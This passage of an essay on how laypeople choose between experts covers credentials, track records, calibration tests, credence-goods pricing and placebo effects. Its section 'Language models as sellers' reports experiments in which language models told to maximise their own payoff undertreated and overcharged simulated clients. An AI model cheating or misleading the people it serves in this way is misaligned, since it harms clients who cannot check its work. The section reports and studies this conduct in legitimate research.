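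A credential is no more reliable than the field behind it, because a school of astrology can also examine its students strictly. Goldman cites a book in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes attacks mental health professionals for having many credentials but little proven expertise. A genuine credential can also be irrelevant. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge matters outside their own field, and a client may not know where a field ends. Credentials can also become outdated. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Levy describes how people with enough money can set up rival institutions that award rival prizes.

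Ratings by "meta-experts", people who can judge the experts, are more specific than a licence. Huang's *Track Records* mentions Lexpert, which ranks lawyers by how often other lawyers recommend them. A patient can do something similar on a small scale by asking a dental nurse which dentist she uses. But clients may not know which raters to trust either.

American courts have the same difficulty, because jurors have to weigh scientific testimony they can't judge. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993, under the governing test, courts admitted such testimony only if its method had gained "general acceptance" in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this test with several criteria for judges to combine. General acceptance was still one of them, and another was whether other scientists had reviewed the work. Under both approaches, judges in effect rely on other experts' opinions to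 decide whose testimony a jury hears.

Grundmann recommends a similar procedure to laypeople. They should first accept working scientists as minimally competent, unless they learn that the science has gone wrong, for example through fraud or political control. They should then believe what nearly all of those scientists agree on. This is good advice for deciding whether smoking causes cancer. It helps the patient less, because there is no scientific consensus about her tooth, even if dentists agree on how deep decay has to be before it needs a filling.

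### Interests

Goldman thinks a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who doesn't gain from his answer more than one who does. Information about experts' interests is often easy to get. He cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the company-funded researchers were biased, because companies may mainly fund analyses of drugs that they already expect to do well. Either way, a reader learns less from a favourable result when a drug company funded the analysis, since 95% of those analyses had no unfavourable conclusion.

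The same figures suggest that advice against the expert's own interest deserves extra weight. A dentist who earns money from fillings gives up income when he tells a patient she doesn't need one. He can still use such advice to mislead her, by talking her out of a small filling this year so that she trusts him when he recommends a crown next year.

Interests are also easy to hide and to allege. Levy notes that the tobacco industry funded research to cultivate friendly experts and to draw attention to real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. To a layperson, the money looked much like any other research grant. People who reject climate science point out that climate researchers depend on grants too. A layperson can see that both sides have interests, but she can't easily tell which interests distorted the results. Goldman worries most about biases that affect a whole field, because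 the experts a layperson consults for confirmation then share them.

### Track records

According to Goldman, a track record is potentially the best of the five sources of evidence because a layperson can use it without relying on any other expert's word. A lucky guess can explain one correct answer to a yes/no question, but it's a poor explanation for a doctor who keeps picking a medicine that works from among tens of thousands. Once a layperson has found a few real experts this way, she can place some trust in the people they trained and the colleagues they recommend.

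A client often can't get an expert's track record, and a juror can't collect one during a trial. The records that experts advertise are easy to manufacture. A swindler can send 1,024 people a prediction about a share price, telling half of them that it will rise and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has seen him make ten correct predictions in a row and is ready to invest. Honest records can also mislead, because a surgeon who accepts only healthy patients will have better results than a more skilful colleague who takes the hard cases.

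Huang built a computer simulation to see what happens when everybody's record is complete, accurate and public. Simulated scientists try to estimate how often a coin lands heads. In each round they toss it once, revise their estimates with varying amounts of error, and get a score for how well they predicted the toss. In one version they work alone, and in the other they also move their estimates towards those of the colleagues with the best records. On average over 600 runs of 100 rounds, the scientists who listened to the top performers were less accurate than those who worked alone, and a scientist's standing among colleagues was a much poorer guide to who was right.

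After a few tosses, the people with the best records are mostly lucky. Everybody moves towards their estimates, and soon the estimates are so similar that nobody can tell good from bad by the records. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, predicting 72% gives an average squared error only 0.0004 worse than predicting 70%. It would take about 8,400 tosses for that difference to reach twice the usual chance variation. In Huang's model, waiting until there were 50 tosses on record before listening to anyone helped the most, and having half the scientists choose their sources at random helped a little.

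The model uses a simulated coin, which is very different from dentistry, and it describes scientists who influence each other rather than their clients. It still gives a reason to be cautious about a young expert's brilliant start, and about assuming that the most respected person in a field became so by being right.

### Levy's case for giving up

Levy thinks that philosophers should stop trying to solve the problem of how laypeople can choose between experts. To know whether experts depend on each other too much, a layperson has to know how much dependence is normal in their field. Biologists, for instance, properly rely on evolutionary theory that they haven't checked themselves. Judging whether a grant corrupted somebody, or whether a past success is relevant to the present question, also takes expertise. If an epidemiologist is unreliable when she judges economics, a layperson can hardly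 do better.

Levy accepts that people use the five criteria and often gain knowledge by doing so, but in his view the criteria only extend existing trust. Somebody who trusts the main universities will trust their graduates, while somebody who trusts a network of cranks checks credentials and funding just as conscientiously and ends up with another crank. Advice to apply the criteria more carefully won't help the second person. Levy would rather change the surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to see and harder for charlatans to imitate. He compares this to the trade associations and laws that replaced personal reputation when buyers and sellers stopped knowing each other.

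This argument is persuasive about disputes such as the one over climate change, where rich and clever people have worked for decades to make the wrong side look respectable. Levy himself remarks that if a criterion could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already. The disputes that last are therefore the ones the criteria have failed to settle, and they are not typical of the choices clients face. A patient choosing between two dentists does not face a well-funded campaign to make one of them look credible, and if one turns out to have no licence, the patient can choose the other.

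Levy also allows that a car owner can compare two mechanics by their repairs. Her trust then rests on something she saw for herself, not merely on trust in somebody else. He is right that she can't learn very much this way, since a good repair may still have been unnecessary. The patient is close to the position he describes when the question is whether the tooth needs a filling.

### What money cannot buy

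John Wentworth's *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* also argues that money can't buy expertise if the buyer can't tell experts from quacks. His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and children from smallpox by scratching their arms and rubbing in pus from a cow with cowpox. Dairy farmers knew that cowpox, a mild illness, prevented smallpox. The king couldn't have bought this knowledge, because thousands of faith healers and physicians also claimed to offer protection and he couldn't tell which claim was true. A huge reward would only have attracted more of them. Studying medicine wouldn't necessarily have helped either, since quacks also take pupils.

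The British and Russian courts could not judge the medical theory behind smallpox inoculation, but they could count how many patients survived it. This meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with matter from a smallpox patient, in the hope of a mild case. In 1721 members of the British royal family wanted to know whether inoculation was safe, and six condemned prisoners in London agreed to undergo it in return for a pardon. All six survived, and one of them then nursed smallpox patients without falling ill. Catherine the Great had herself inoculated in 1768.

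Louis could have tested cowpox in the same way, by having ten volunteers infected with cowpox and then, once they recovered, inoculated with smallpox. Suppose inoculation with smallpox makes nine out of ten unprotected people at least mildly ill. If cowpox does nothing, the chance that all ten volunteers stay well after inoculation is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. One trial would have been enough to tell Jesty from a faith healer, although it would have put the volunteers at risk.

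Wentworth's argument still holds in a narrower form. Testing a thousand remedies on ten people each takes ten thousand people, so the king needed some reason to try the farmer's idea early on. Somebody at court also had to think of running a trial. And smallpox suits a trial unusually well, because the result appears within weeks and a layperson can see it. Money can't buy a comparable trial of a computer system's security. Wentworth advises reading a little about the competing views, looking at who profits, and trying things out oneself where possible, while accepting that no rule of thumb fully replaces expertise.

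### Tests with known answers

In 1535 the Venetian mathematics teacher Niccolò Tartaglia and his rival Antonio Maria Fiore each set the other thirty problems in a contest. Tartaglia solved all of Fiore's, which were cubic equations. A spectator who could not solve $x^3+6x=20$ could still check that 2 is a solution by substituting it for $x$.

Clients can set similar tests when they have questions with known answers. A company hiring a software tester can plant faults in a program and count how many the tester finds. A single patient can't do much of this, but an insurer hiring dentists can show each candidate old X-rays of teeth that somebody later opened.

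Short tests prove less than people expect. An expert who is wrong in 10% of cases gets through 30 cases without an error with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. So a perfect score on 30 cases still allows, at 95% confidence, a true error rate of almost 10%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the client needs 299 cases without an error. A pass mark of 18 out of 20 gives these results:

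| How often the candidate is right | Chance of scoring 18 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

The test keeps out most candidates who are right 70% of the time, but it also turns away almost a third of those who are right 90% of the time. As more of the weaker candidates take it, the chance that at least one passes rises, reaching about 51% with twenty of them. An insurer that tests twenty dentists and hires the best scorer should test that dentist again with new X-rays.

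The mix of cases matters as much as their number. If 18 of the 20 teeth are sound, a dentist who says "sound" every time without looking gets 18 right. The client should count missed decay separately from healthy teeth wrongly marked for drilling, and include enough decayed and sound teeth to measure both. The cases also have to resemble the real work. Fiore's thirty problems were all of one type, for which Tartaglia had found a method, so the spectators learned nothing about Tartaglia's geometry from his solving them.

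The candidate must also work without help. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can answer almost any question about it by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max would do very well on a take-home test. A client who only needs correct answers may not mind, as long as the friend remains available.

A known-answer test measures what an expert can do, but he may act differently when he stands to make money. For example, a dentist who drills healthy teeth for profit can still identify every healthy tooth in an exam.

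### Why an ignorant forecaster can pass

Many experts give probabilities instead of definite answers, and one way to test them is to check their *calibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. But in a town where it rains on three days out of ten, somebody who says "30%" every day will pass this test without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

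That trick requires knowing the town's average, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can pass in the long run without it, whatever the weather does. He needs only his past scores and a source of random numbers. Suppose he forecasts only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and for each forecast keeps a tally of how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than he forecast. It can't have rained less than forecast on his "0%" days or more than forecast on his "100%" days. If one of the tallies is exactly zero, he uses that forecast. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the tally switches from too much rain to too little.

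Suppose the forecaster has had four rainy days too many on his "40%" days and two too few on his "50%" days. He now picks his forecast at random, saying "40%" with probability 1/3 and "50%" with probability 2/3. If it rains, a "50%" forecast reduces the shortfall, while a "40%" forecast adds to the excess. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With these probabilities, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel out either way, so his tallies grow much more slowly than the number of days, apart from a small error due to rounding to the nearest 10%. Even an opponent who controlled the weather and knew his method couldn't expose him, as long as she had to choose the weather before seeing that day's pick.

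A cleverer test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that meets two conditions. The test must reach a verdict after a fixed number of days, and somebody who knows the true probabilities must pass it with, say, 95% probability, whatever those probabilities are. The ignorant forecaster can then pass with the same probability. To see why, imagine a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and an opponent chooses the weather to make him fail. If the forecaster knew the probabilities the opponent was using, he could announce them and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, he can do equally well without knowing them, by choosing his forecasts at random in the right way.

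*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to tests with no fixed end, provided that a decision to fail the forecaster on a given day depends only on the weather and his forecasts up to that day. These theorems show that a suitable random method exists, but it may be very hard to compute. They describe what a determined fraud could do, but most bad forecasters don't try that hard to pass. In practice, good calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge.

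Comparing two forecasters gives a different result from testing one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that one within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. The test picks the forecaster whose forecasts gave the actual weather a higher probability. Suppose an informed forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on half the days and 10% on the other half, while an ignorant one always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated. On each day she leans the right way, her forecast made the actual weather 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as his did. On each day she leans the wrong way, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If she leans the right way on nine of ten days, the combined ratio is $1.8^9\times0.2$, or about 40 to 1 in her favour.

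An insurer could do this with two dentists by giving them the same old X-rays and asking each for the probability that the tooth in each one was decayed. The dentists have to answer separately, since an ignorant dentist who can see a good one's answers will copy them. The theorem also assumes that one of the two really knows. If neither does, the comparison rewards the luckier one.

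## Setting pay and liability before the work starts

A client who can't judge whether a repair is needed can still look at what the mechanic earns from each answer. In a simple model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, every client has a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. The mechanic finds out when he examines the car. A major repair fixes both kinds of problem, and a minor repair fixes only the minor kind.

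Suppose the minor repair costs the mechanic €20 and the major one €60, half of all cars need the major repair, and a working car is worth €100 to its owner. The owner sees the price list before she leaves the car, and afterwards she can see which repair the mechanic did.

| Prices (minor, major) | Mechanic's margins | What he sells if he only cares about money | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
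| €50, €70 | €30, €10 | the minor repair to everyone | €0 |
| €30, €90 | €10, €30 | the major repair to everyone | €10 |
| €40, €80 | €20, €20 | the repair the car needs | €40 |

With the first list, every owner pays €50 and half of them get back a car that still doesn't work. With the second, every car works, but half the owners have paid for a major repair they didn't need. With the third, the mechanic earns €20 whatever he finds, so an honest diagnosis costs him nothing. If $p$ stands for a price and $c$ for a cost, the condition is

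$$p_{\text{major}}-c_{\text{major}}=p_{\text{minor}}-c_{\text{minor}}$$

The mechanic has his own reason to offer equal margins, as long as owners can work out what he will do under each price list. If he switches from €50 and €70 to €55 and €95, he earns €35 on every car instead of €30, and the owner's expected gain rises from €0 to €25. Both do better because he no longer wastes work on repairs that fail. If several garages compete, they push the equal margins down towards zero.

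Garages that set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them may come close to equal margins. The standard times matter because a mechanic who bills for the hours he says he worked can overstate them. A busy mechanic also gives up other work during each job. In Emons's model, a fully booked expert stays honest only if the two treatments he can offer earn him the same per hour, so a job that takes three times as long needs three times the margin.

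This arrangement depends on the owner knowing the costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "obviously a very strong assumption". Without that knowledge, a price list of €50 and €70 seems to encourage selling the more expensive repair. The owner can ask for an itemised quote for both repairs before the diagnosis, but she may not be able to tell whether the items are priced fairly.

### Liability and a single price

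If the owner can't see which repair the mechanic did, equal margins no longer protect her. With prices of €40 and €80, he can do the minor repair, which costs him €20, charge €80 for the major one and keep €60.

If he is instead liable, meaning that he has to get the car working, he will do the major repair when the car needs it but still charge €80 every time. A single price of €60 for any repair solves this. He has no higher price to charge, and a needless major repair would cost him an extra €40 without raising the bill. On average the owner pays €60, the same as with prices of €40 and €80.

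A fixed price without liability is a bad deal for the client because the mechanic earns €40 on a minor repair and nothing on a major one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of health maintenance organisations, American bodies that provide medical care to members for a fixed fee. These organisations save money by avoiding unnecessary treatment, but they also save money by leaving out necessary treatment, unless legal penalties or damage to their reputation would cost them more than they save.

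Liability for repairs usually takes the form of a warranty. If a mechanic tries the minor repair on a car that needs the major one, and then has to fix the car for free, he spends €80 instead of €60. This deters him only if the fault shows up before the warranty ends, the owner comes back, and the garage is still in business.

An owner who has a warranty and can see which repair the mechanic did doesn't need equal margins, as long as the major repair earns the mechanic no more than the minor one. Even the price list of €50 and €70 is then safe.

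### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the expert diagnoses correctly and does the right thing when both repairs pay him equally well. Honest treatment at no extra cost also requires that clients are all alike, that they stay for the repair after the diagnosis, and that either the expert is liable or the client can see the repair.

If owners cannot see which repair was done and the mechanic is not liable when it fails, a selfish mechanic does the minor repair on every car and charges for the major one. Owners who expect this will pay at most €50, since only half the cars will work afterwards. If he asks for more, they stay away, and cars that were worth repairing go unrepaired.

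Differences between clients cause problems when a garage has no competitors. Some owners may know that their old cars are more likely to need the major repair. If the garage has to use one price list, it treats everyone honestly but may charge more than those owners are willing to pay. If it can offer several, it sells an honest diagnosis to owners who probably have a minor problem, and offers the others a major repair at a discount without really checking whether they need it. When clients differ in how much they value a working car, the result is undertreatment instead. In the model, competition between garages removes these problems.

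The single price can break down when clients are free to leave after the diagnosis. Owners with minor problems pay more than their repairs cost the garage, which covers the losses on major ones, so a rival can attract them by doing only minor repairs for less. Garages then specialise, and owners with major problems end up paying for two diagnoses. In the example, competition would otherwise bring the single price down to €40, the average cost of a repair. The arrangement breaks up if a diagnosis costs the owner less than €20, including her time. The economist Asher Wolinsky saw a similar pattern in car repair, where some drivers try a backyard garage first and go to a certified dealer if the problem is serious. This problem doesn't arise when clients can see which repair they got, because garages can then price each repair according to its cost.

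### The laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 students, using the same proportions as the example: costs of 2 and 6, a value of 10, and an even chance of needing the major treatment. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four experts and four clients, and earned an average of €14. Anyone who stayed out of a trade received 1.6 points for that round. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of liability, verifiability, reputation (clients could recognise experts they had dealt with) and competition (clients could choose among the four experts), with each either present or absent.

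Without reputation or competition, the results were as follows. Efficiency here means the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Rule | Clients who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | impossible |
| liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 75% |
| both | 82% | 81% | impossible | impossible |

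Theory predicted no trade in the first row and full efficiency in the other three. Results with liability came close to the prediction, but verifiability made almost no difference.

Verifiability failed mainly because it depends on equal margins for both treatments, and the experts rarely set them. About 95% of their price lists had a higher margin on the minor treatment. The most popular list charged 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, which divides the gains equally if the expert is honest but gives him margins of 4 and 2. Only about 4% of lists had equal margins, and even then the experts overtreated 40% of the clients who needed the minor treatment. That is a small part of the data, but it casts doubt on the assumption that experts provide the right treatment when they earn the same from either one.

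Many experts acted selfishly, but even with neither rule in force, 27% gave every client the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Clients learned slowly from bad experiences. They traded 57% of the time in the round after a treatment that worked, and 32% of the time in the round after an undertreatment. On average they earned 1.0 points a round, less than they would have earned by never trading.

Reputation helped a little where clients had no other protection. It raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but it didn't significantly improve efficiency. Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more clients. Without liability or verifiability, it left efficiency at 13%, because experts undertreated the extra clients too. With verifiability, competition raised efficiency from 16% to 34%, and adding reputation brought it to 46%, still far below what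 liability achieved alone.

When experts were liable, competition mostly shifted earnings from experts to clients. Clients' earnings rose from 2.1 to 4.6 points a round, while experts' fell from 3.4 to 1.2, less than they would have earned by staying out. Clients who get a guarantee can therefore still benefit from comparing prices.

Liability is harder to enforce in practice than it was in the laboratory, where the software prevented liable experts from undertreating anyone. A real client has to notice the failure, show that the expert caused it, and collect the money. Liability is also harder to write into a contract when good work sometimes fails. A surgeon who had to pay for every bad outcome would have a strong reason to turn away the sickest patients.

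### Undercover patients, passengers and car owners

Researchers have also measured mistreatment in real markets by sending in clients whose needs they already knew. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty of them (28%) recommended treatment. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often, which suggests that money played a part, though some of the fifty may have honestly misread an ambiguous spot. The study used only one patient, and the rate could be very different for another.

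*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas and colleagues, 2013) reports on 348 taxi rides in Athens by passengers who posed as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. Drivers took longer detours, a form of overtreatment, with passengers who didn't seem to know the city. Passengers who also seemed not to know the local fares were about 15 percentage points more likely to be overcharged through a manipulated bill. The drivers adapted the kind of fraud to what the passenger couldn't check. The fare system can reduce the temptation to take detours. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the fixed part of a taxi fare rewards a driver for finishing quickly and finding the next passenger.

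In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), Henry Schneider arranged several faults in a car and took it to garages. Mechanics recommended unnecessary repairs on 27% of the visits and missed faults that needed repair on 77%. Greed doesn't easily explain the missed faults, because a mechanic earns nothing from a fault he doesn't report. Equal margins would not have helped much, since they remove a reason to lie without giving the mechanic a reason to look carefully. Schneider also found little sign that mechanics did better work for a customer who might come back.

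Who pays also affects the bill. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods*, took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but rose by more than 80% when the shop learned an insurer would pay. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and from hours nobody had worked. Where the policy allows it, a client can avoid this by getting a written quote before mentioning the insurance.

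### Separating diagnosis from treatment

The client can also pay one expert to find the problem and another to fix it. A mechanic who charges a flat fee for inspections and does no repairs earns the same whatever he finds. Many countries apply this idea to medicine by having doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them.

There is evidence that it matters whether the expert who recommends a treatment also provides it. Dulleck and colleagues report a study of Japan, where many doctors have also sold the drugs they prescribe. In it, Iizuka (2007) found that the profit on each drug affected what doctors prescribed, even after he allowed for the patients' health. They also cite Afendulis and Kessler (2007), who found that combining diagnosis and treatment of coronary artery disease raised costs but, under some conditions, improved patients' results.

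The main drawback of a separate inspection is that somebody has to do part of the work twice. Darby and Karni observed that it is easier to repair a transmission while it is open than to reassemble it and drive to another garage. For an operation, a second diagnosis may mean another anaesthetic. In the earlier example, selling the major repair to everyone wastes an average of €20 per car, because half the owners get a repair that costs €40 more than the one they needed. Selling the minor repair to everyone loses €30 per car. A separate inspection is therefore worth buying if it costs less than the owner would otherwise lose, on average, under a badly designed price list.

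Separation also works only if the two experts do no business together. An inspector who receives a commission from the garage shares the garage's interest. An inspector on a flat fee still has little reason to work hard, and the client can't easily tell a thorough inspection from a quick one.

### Do informed clients fare better?

If the problem is that the expert knows more than the client, clients who know as much as the expert should get better treatment. Doctors who become patients provide a test of this. *Revisiting the Most Informed Consumer of Surgical Services* (Domenighetti and colleagues, 1993) compared how often doctors and the general population in the Swiss canton of Ticino had seven common operations. The general population had higher rates for all of them except appendix removal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a similar Swiss finding from Emons that the average person is a third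 more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations.

Factors other than knowledge could help explain the gap. Doctors may be healthier, find it harder to take time off for an operation, or get more careful treatment because the surgeon is a colleague. The lower rate also doesn't prove that the other patients' operations were unnecessary, since doctors could be having too few.

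In *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, Frakes, Gruber and Jena used records from the American military's health system to check whether doctors, as patients, received more of the care that guidelines recommend and less of the care classed as wasteful. The doctors did only slightly better than comparable patients, and not on every measure. They conclude that patients' lack of knowledge explains only a small part of why patients get too little recommended care and too much wasteful care.

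The two studies measure different things in different systems, so both can be right. Swiss surgeons often earned a fee for each operation, while many military doctors receive a salary and gain little from overtreating. A patient's knowledge should help most where the expert has a reason to mislead. But if doctors who know the guidelines get much the same care as other patients, someone who reads about her condition for an evening probably shouldn't expect much better care.

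The undercover studies also gave mixed results on whether being informed protects customers. Knowing the way across Athens protected passengers from detours, but the Swiss dentists did not recommend significantly less treatment when the patient seemed well informed. A passenger who knows the route can object at the first wrong turn, while a patient who has read about tooth decay still has to rely on the dentist to interpret the X-ray. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports that in a later field experiment by Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023), customers who could diagnose the problem themselves did not get better outcomes.

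### Language models as sellers

Erlei's own experiment put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet into almost the same market as the students, but for a single round. As an expert, the model set prices, chose treatments and decided what to charge. In three versions, Erlei told it either to maximise its own payoff, maximise the combined payoff of expert and client, or care only about fairness between the two. In a fourth, he gave it no objective.

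| Objective | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| own payoff | undertreated and overcharged | undertreated | overcharged |
| none given | mostly dishonest | mostly dishonest | overcharged |
| fairness | mostly honest | undertreated about half the time | charged honestly 98% of the time |
| combined payoff | honest | honest | overcharged 92% of the time |

The bottom row follows from the instruction, although it looks inconsistent. Overcharging doesn't change the total, so a model can overcharge and still maximise the total.

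When language models also played the clients, all of them approached an expert if the expert was liable, and none did otherwise. Human clients were more willing to take a risk. With no rule in force, 66% approached a human expert, but only 44% to 50% approached a model that was maximising its own payoff. Their trust in human experts was partly justified, since about 70% of those experts treated all their clients honestly.

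With no rule, replacing human experts with the selfish model reduced total income from 61% of the maximum to about 38%. In the version where the model had seen no data from earlier markets, four clients together earned 3.6 points, compared with 7.4 with human experts and 6.4 if they had all stayed out. The experts' side earned more than it had with human experts. With liability, total income was about 84% of the maximum with either kind of expert, but in most versions clients still earned less with the model because it charged high prices.

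Repeating the game for 16 rounds did not make selfish models honest. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both clients and experts. The clients entered the market once prices had fallen, but they paid attention to how low the prices were and ignored the margins. The selfish experts kept undertreating almost everyone. In one condition, clients could recognise the experts who had cheated them, yet each group of four earned only 55 points over the whole game and would have earned 102 by staying out.

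Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions over to the model, and most of them did. When they could also choose its objective, a small majority picked fairness or the combined payoff. Letting experts choose helped clients only if clients could see the choice. With no rule in force, showing clients each model's objective raised the share of clients who approached an expert from 66% to 80%, and total income from 52% to 74% of the maximum. The share of experts who picked a selfish model fell from 53% to 11%.

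Disclosure of a model's objective could thus become another term to settle before the work starts. In this experiment, disclosure improved efficiency more than verifiability did, but the clients knew the researcher was telling them the truth. With no rule, experts earned the most when all the models were selfish and clients couldn't see their objectives, so a real expert in such a market would have good reason to misstate the objective. Even a true statement may not be enough. When verifiability was the only rule, the model told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half the clients who needed the major treatment.

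## Why feeling better does not show that the work was good

Liability protects a client only if she can tell whether the work solved her problem. That is easy when a repaired car starts to leak again. It is harder when a man has his bad back treated and feels better a week later. He naturally credits the treatment, but he might have felt just as good without it. People who treat backs for a living can make the same mistake.

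### Four reasons for improvement after a useless treatment

Suppose the treatment did nothing for the man's back. There are still four reasons why he might report an improvement.

- *Natural recovery.* Headaches, colds and most attacks of back pain go away on their own.
- *Regression to the mean.* An unusually bad measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one without any intervention. People with a complaint that comes and goes usually seek help when it is at its worst.
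- *The placebo effect.* Receiving or expecting treatment can itself cause a change, whatever the treatment contains.
- *Polite reporting.* He may tell the therapist that he feels better because she was kind and worked hard. His pain is the same, but his answer is different. Politeness can raise satisfaction ratings in the same way.

Regression to the mean is the least intuitive of these. Suppose the man scores his pain every week from 0 to 10. His scores average 5, and the correlation between one week's score and the next is 0.5. If the correlation were 1, an equally bad week would follow every bad week, and if it were 0, this week's score would say nothing about next week's. At 0.5, he can expect half of any departure from his average to remain a week later. He seeks help when his pain reaches 8, so his expected score a week later, without treatment, is

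$$5+0.5\times(8-5)=6.5$$

On average, his pain falls by a point and a half whatever treatment he takes. The drop comes entirely from the timing of his visit. His long-run average is still 5, so his back isn't healing. If he had gone in a week when his pain was 2, he could have expected it to rise to 3.5, and he might have blamed the therapist. Regression to the mean also occurs outside medicine. A company that hires a consultant after its worst quarter in years can usually expect the next quarter to be better.

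Researchers can estimate how much these effects contribute by randomly assigning patients to a real treatment, a placebo or nothing. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) combined the results of 37 such trials, which had 2,900 patients in total. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations (a unit based on how much patients differ from each other), patients on a placebo by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. So about 24% of the improvement in treated patients would have happened anyway, and the placebo accounted for another 20%. These shares differed a lot between medical conditions.

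| Condition | Improvement with no treatment, as a share of that with treatment | Improvement with a placebo, as a share of that with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| nausea | 45% | 73% |
| smoking | 40% | 59% |
| depression | 35% | 43% |
| phobia | 34% | 74% |
| acute pain | 25% | 23% |
| chronic pain | 12% | 40% |

Some of these rows are based on very few patients, which is probably why a placebo seems to do slightly worse than nothing for acute pain. The remaining 56% may also overstate the effect of the treatments. Most of these treatments were psychological or physical, many were acupuncture, and Krogsbøll and colleagues suspect that patients often knew whether they were getting the real treatment.

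They also found a sign of regression to the mean. In three of four trials on high blood pressure, the researchers had waited four to eight weeks before assigning patients to groups. By then the unusually high readings had fallen, and the patients' blood pressure changed very little afterwards.

### The asthma trial

Asthma narrows the airways, and a spirometer can show by how much. The patient blows into the device as hard as she can, and it records how much air she forces out in one second. *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) used this measurement to compare changes in patients' lung function with how much better the patients felt.

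The researchers screened 79 people and enrolled 46 with mild to moderate asthma whose spirometer readings had risen by at least 12% after a dose of albuterol, a drug that widens the airways. Each patient was to make 12 visits, three to seven days apart. Before each visit, patients had to go without short-acting asthma drugs for at least 8 hours and long-acting ones for at least 24. In each set of four visits, they received an albuterol inhaler, an inhaler without the drug, sham acupuncture and no treatment, one per visit in random order. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew which inhaler contained the drug. At every visit, the researchers repeated the spirometer test every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients then rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages. The results come from the 39 patients who finished.

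| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in lung function | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Visits with a gain of at least 12% | 77% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Improvement patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Patients who thought the treatment was real | 73% | 66% | 85% | – |

The last column makes the trial especially informative, because most drug trials have no untreated group. Lung function rose almost as much in patients who just blew into the spirometer again as in those given the placebo inhaler. Without that comparison, a reader would have concluded that the placebo inhaler opened the airways by 7.5%. The placebos did nothing measurable for the lungs, yet patients felt about as much relief from them as from the drug, which improved lung function nearly three times as much as no treatment. The gap between 50% and 45% could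 easily be chance, although a trial this small can't rule out a modest real difference.

Patients were also poor at guessing whether they had received the real treatment. Of those using the real inhaler, 73% believed it was real, compared with 66% of those using the dummy, so a patient's belief that she had received the drug was almost no evidence that she had. Patients given the sham acupuncture were the most likely to believe their treatment was real.

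The measure of relief has some weaknesses. The researchers made up the scale themselves, patients could not use it to report feeling worse, and they didn't ask how breathless patients were before each treatment, so some may have had few symptoms to relieve. Part of the gap between 21% and 45% may also lie in how patients answered. Krogsbøll and colleagues point out that untreated patients may feel deprived and judge their symptoms more harshly. Wechsler and colleagues think polite reporting is an unlikely explanation, because patients reported some improvement even after receiving nothing, but this is not fully convincing, since a patient who knows she received nothing has no treatment to be polite about.

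### How large placebo effects are

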